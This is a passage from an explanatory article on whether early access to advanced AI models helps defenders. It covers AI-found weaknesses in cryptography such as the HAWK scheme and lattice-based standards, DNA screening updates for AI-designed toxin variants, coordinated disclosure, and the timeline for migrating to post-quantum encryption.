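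The researchers privately told suppliers, screening companies and biosecurity experts about the method before publishing it in October 2025. The advance notice allowed them to improve the screening software together before publication. The result was a concrete defence, as the updated tools caught about 97% of the variants that a computer predicted were most likely to work. Nobody made the toxins to check those predictions, however, and better software doesn't help when suppliers don't screen orders.

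The remedy worked quickly because it was a software update, as in cybersecurity. Rules and vaccines take longer. In April 2024 the White House issued a screening framework for DNA bought with federal money, and its main requirements were due to start a year later. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

A head start of four or five months, about what Glasswing's partners had over attackers with open-weight models, would end before a vaccine was ready, even if it were developed as quickly as the first COVID-19 vaccine. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, which was exceptionally fast. Moderna had designed its own vaccine within days of seeing the sequence. Trials, manufacturing and distribution took nearly all the remaining time, so a model that designs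 vaccines faster would save little time. Developers would also have to know which pathogen to work on.

### A flaw in a scheme that nobody used yet

Early access has had a clearer success in cryptography. Browsers use digital signatures to check that websites are authentic, but a large enough quantum computer could break most signature schemes in use today. In 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked for new schemes that could withstand such an attack. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

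HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but nobody knew whether that was possible. The model found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the estimated cost of recovering the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, which makes the attack

2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million

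times cheaper. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, the same day it appeared on NIST's public mailing list. No product used HAWK, so its designers and NIST could change or reject the scheme without anyone having to replace anything. NIST's reviewers might have found the flaw later, as they did with flaws in other candidates, but a flaw is much easier to deal with if it is found before adoption. The designers also didn't need access to Mythos Preview to benefit from the finding.

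They did need a result they could trust. The attack on HAWK was easy to check because Anthropic could run it. The model also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, in a version weakened to 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. Nobody can run that attack in practice. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic expects checking to become a bottleneck in cryptography, as it has with software flaws.

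### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, based on work with unreleased Claude models. One presents a quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards that organisations are adopting to protect against quantum computers.

The attack is "asymptotically" faster than earlier ones, meaning it is faster once keys are large enough. Suppose an old attack takes 2^*n* steps for a key of size *n*, and a new one takes 2^(900 + *n*/2). The new attack is faster only when *n* is above 1,800. At *n* = 128, it takes 2⁹⁶⁴ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for the old one.

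Anthropic's real attack is similarly impractical at the sizes people use. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer who helped assess it, said it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to work against even the weakest versions of the two standards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. But the result makes the standards' long-term security less certain. An independent group of cryptographers expects somebody to improve the attack soon and asked NIST to prioritise standards based on more varied mathematics, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

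Before publishing its papers on a theoretical attack on advanced encryption, Anthropic shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government. Researchers learned of the finding after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), and by the last weekend of the month people were speculating that AI had broken modern encryption. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had a draft, publicly reassured cryptocurrency owners before the papers came out. He later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to people like him (The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026)). Sharing drafts gave the experts time to check the work, but once rumours began, Anthropic could also have announced that deployed systems were safe without revealing the attack.

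### Weaknesses that the companies won't describe

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed far less about a separate discovery that affects encryption already in use. In a joint statement published by OpenAI on 5 December, they wrote that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing a programming mistake won't remove them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

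Neither company has named the affected algorithms, explained its methods or given exact dates. Both recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, which suggests that the problem lies in the older public-key algorithms it replaces. Those algorithms let two computers set up a secure connection without any earlier contact.

The US government knew first, and the companies consulted it closely on what to publish and when. Some large technology companies also heard before the public did. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" that was "a big deal", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press report. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, knew enough about the discovery to call it new and "valid".

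The NSA tried to control the research as well as the announcement. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography work. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes a narrower request to keep the work within small teams that coordinate with the agency. In their statement, the companies argue that testing should continue because adversaries could make the same discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop cryptographic attacks.

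Ordinary coordinated disclosure wouldn't work here, because so many organisations use the same encryption algorithm that nobody can tell them all in confidence. If the companies named the algorithm, defenders would know what to replace first, but attackers would also know where to look. Rival laboratories can already tell from the vague announcement that there is something to find.

### Why did the White House call the threat neither immediate nor widespread?

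On 3 December the White House said that officials and AI companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", CNA reports. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA had issued that assessment the day before. They said they had consulted the technology companies, but they published no technical evidence, such as which algorithms are affected or what an attack would cost.

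The public therefore has to rely on the judgement of agencies and companies that have seen the findings. Britain's agreement adds some support. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that the NCSC endorsed the American assessment and that Whitehouse told people not to worry about the security of their bank accounts. But officials and companies have a reason to prevent panic, and outsiders can't check their reasoning.

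The wording could also describe a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but some years away. On 2 December the NSA separately called the discoveries, together with quantum computers, a "significant threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents the two statements as a disagreement, but quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who argues that they address different questions. An attack that nobody can carry out today still matters if adversaries are recording encrypted messages now to read later, which the NSA says they are already doing.

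OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to complete their migration in the first half of 2027, rather than "several years out", and to finish critical systems sooner. They know more about the weaknesses than almost anyone, and they apparently don't want to wait for the 2031 target that American and British authorities have set. But they can also move faster than most organisations, so their earlier deadline doesn't prove that an attack is close.

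### Replacing a cipher takes years

The remedy for these weaknesses exists only because cryptographers spent years preparing for quantum computers. NIST took ten years to standardise it, according to the White House's June 2026 memorandum *M 26 15 Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography*. If AI had found the weaknesses in 2016, defenders would have had no tested replacement.

Even with standards available, an organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old algorithms, including in products from its suppliers. Two computers can use a new algorithm only if both support it, so a bank can't switch off the old one while its customers and partners still need it. Some devices lack the memory or processing power to run the new algorithms. Others have the old method built into the hardware that checks whether an update is genuine, and MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate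 Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that such hardware may be impossible to update. If it is, the owner has to buy a new device.

Whitehouse compared the move to post-quantum encryption to preparing computers for the year 2000, in remarks reported by LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. The NCSC wants organisations to have a plan by 2028, finish the most urgent changes by 2031 and complete the move by 2035. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, presumably because a few browser makers and cloud companies handle so much of it. The internal networks of large organisations are the hardest part to change.

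Migration can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Cryptographers often use a rule named after Michele Mosca. Let *k* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *m* the number of years until the organisation has migrated, and *Z* the number of years until an attacker can break the old encryption. Some data will be exposed too early if

*k* + *m* > *Z*.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 15 years and the hospital takes four years to migrate to new encryption. The old encryption then has to hold for 19 years. Migrating in six months reduces that only to 15.5 years, because an attacker could copy records on the last day before the migration finishes and decrypt them later. A new mathematical attack shortens without warning the time until the old encryption can be broken (*Z*), so early notice is valuable even if it comes years before the attack is practical.

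Organisations can reduce the risk before they finish. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that they can't fix immediately. The independent cryptographers recommend hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. They also recommend designing systems so that engineers can replace an algorithm quickly. The lattice papers make this advice more important, since the replacements may have weaknesses too.

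### When does advance notice help?

Advance notice of a danger helps when identifiable defenders have a remedy and enough time to apply it. The cases differ in whether the defenders, the remedy or the time was missing.

| Danger | Who could act | Remedy | Enough time? | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | Banks | Stop accepting a voice as proof of identity | No, cloning was already on sale | None found |
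| Disguised toxins | DNA suppliers | Update screening software | Yes | Better detection in tests |
| A new pathogen | Vaccine makers, health agencies | A vaccine, once they know the pathogen | Probably not | None found |
| The flaw in HAWK | Its designers and NIST | Change or reject the scheme | Yes | The flaw came to light before anyone used it |
| Weaknesses in current encryption | Nearly every organisation | Post-quantum cryptography | Unknown | Too early to judge |

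The two clear successes involved small groups that received the technical details and could check the danger themselves. In both cases, the researchers shared a finding, so the defenders didn't need early access to a model. Sharing findings makes it easier to help people who could never qualify for Glasswing or Daybreak, but someone at a developer or research group has to look for dangers on their behalf.

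Defenders also need a reason to act. Banks could have applied a remedy for cloned voices in 2023, but some apparently preferred the convenience of voice checks. Many companies have likewise put off the move to post-quantum cryptography. ITPro cites a report that only 27% are on course to protect themselves in good time. The two AI companies have so far only promised to meet their new deadline, and it will take months to see whether others speed up.

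When a defense takes longer to build than any head start early access is likely to give, defenders have to begin before a model shows that they need it. Cryptographers started preparing for quantum computers early, and their work now protects against a danger they hadn't planned for. In biology, hospitals and governments could invest in protective equipment, better ventilation and faster vaccine production, which would help against many pathogens, whether or not AI was involved.
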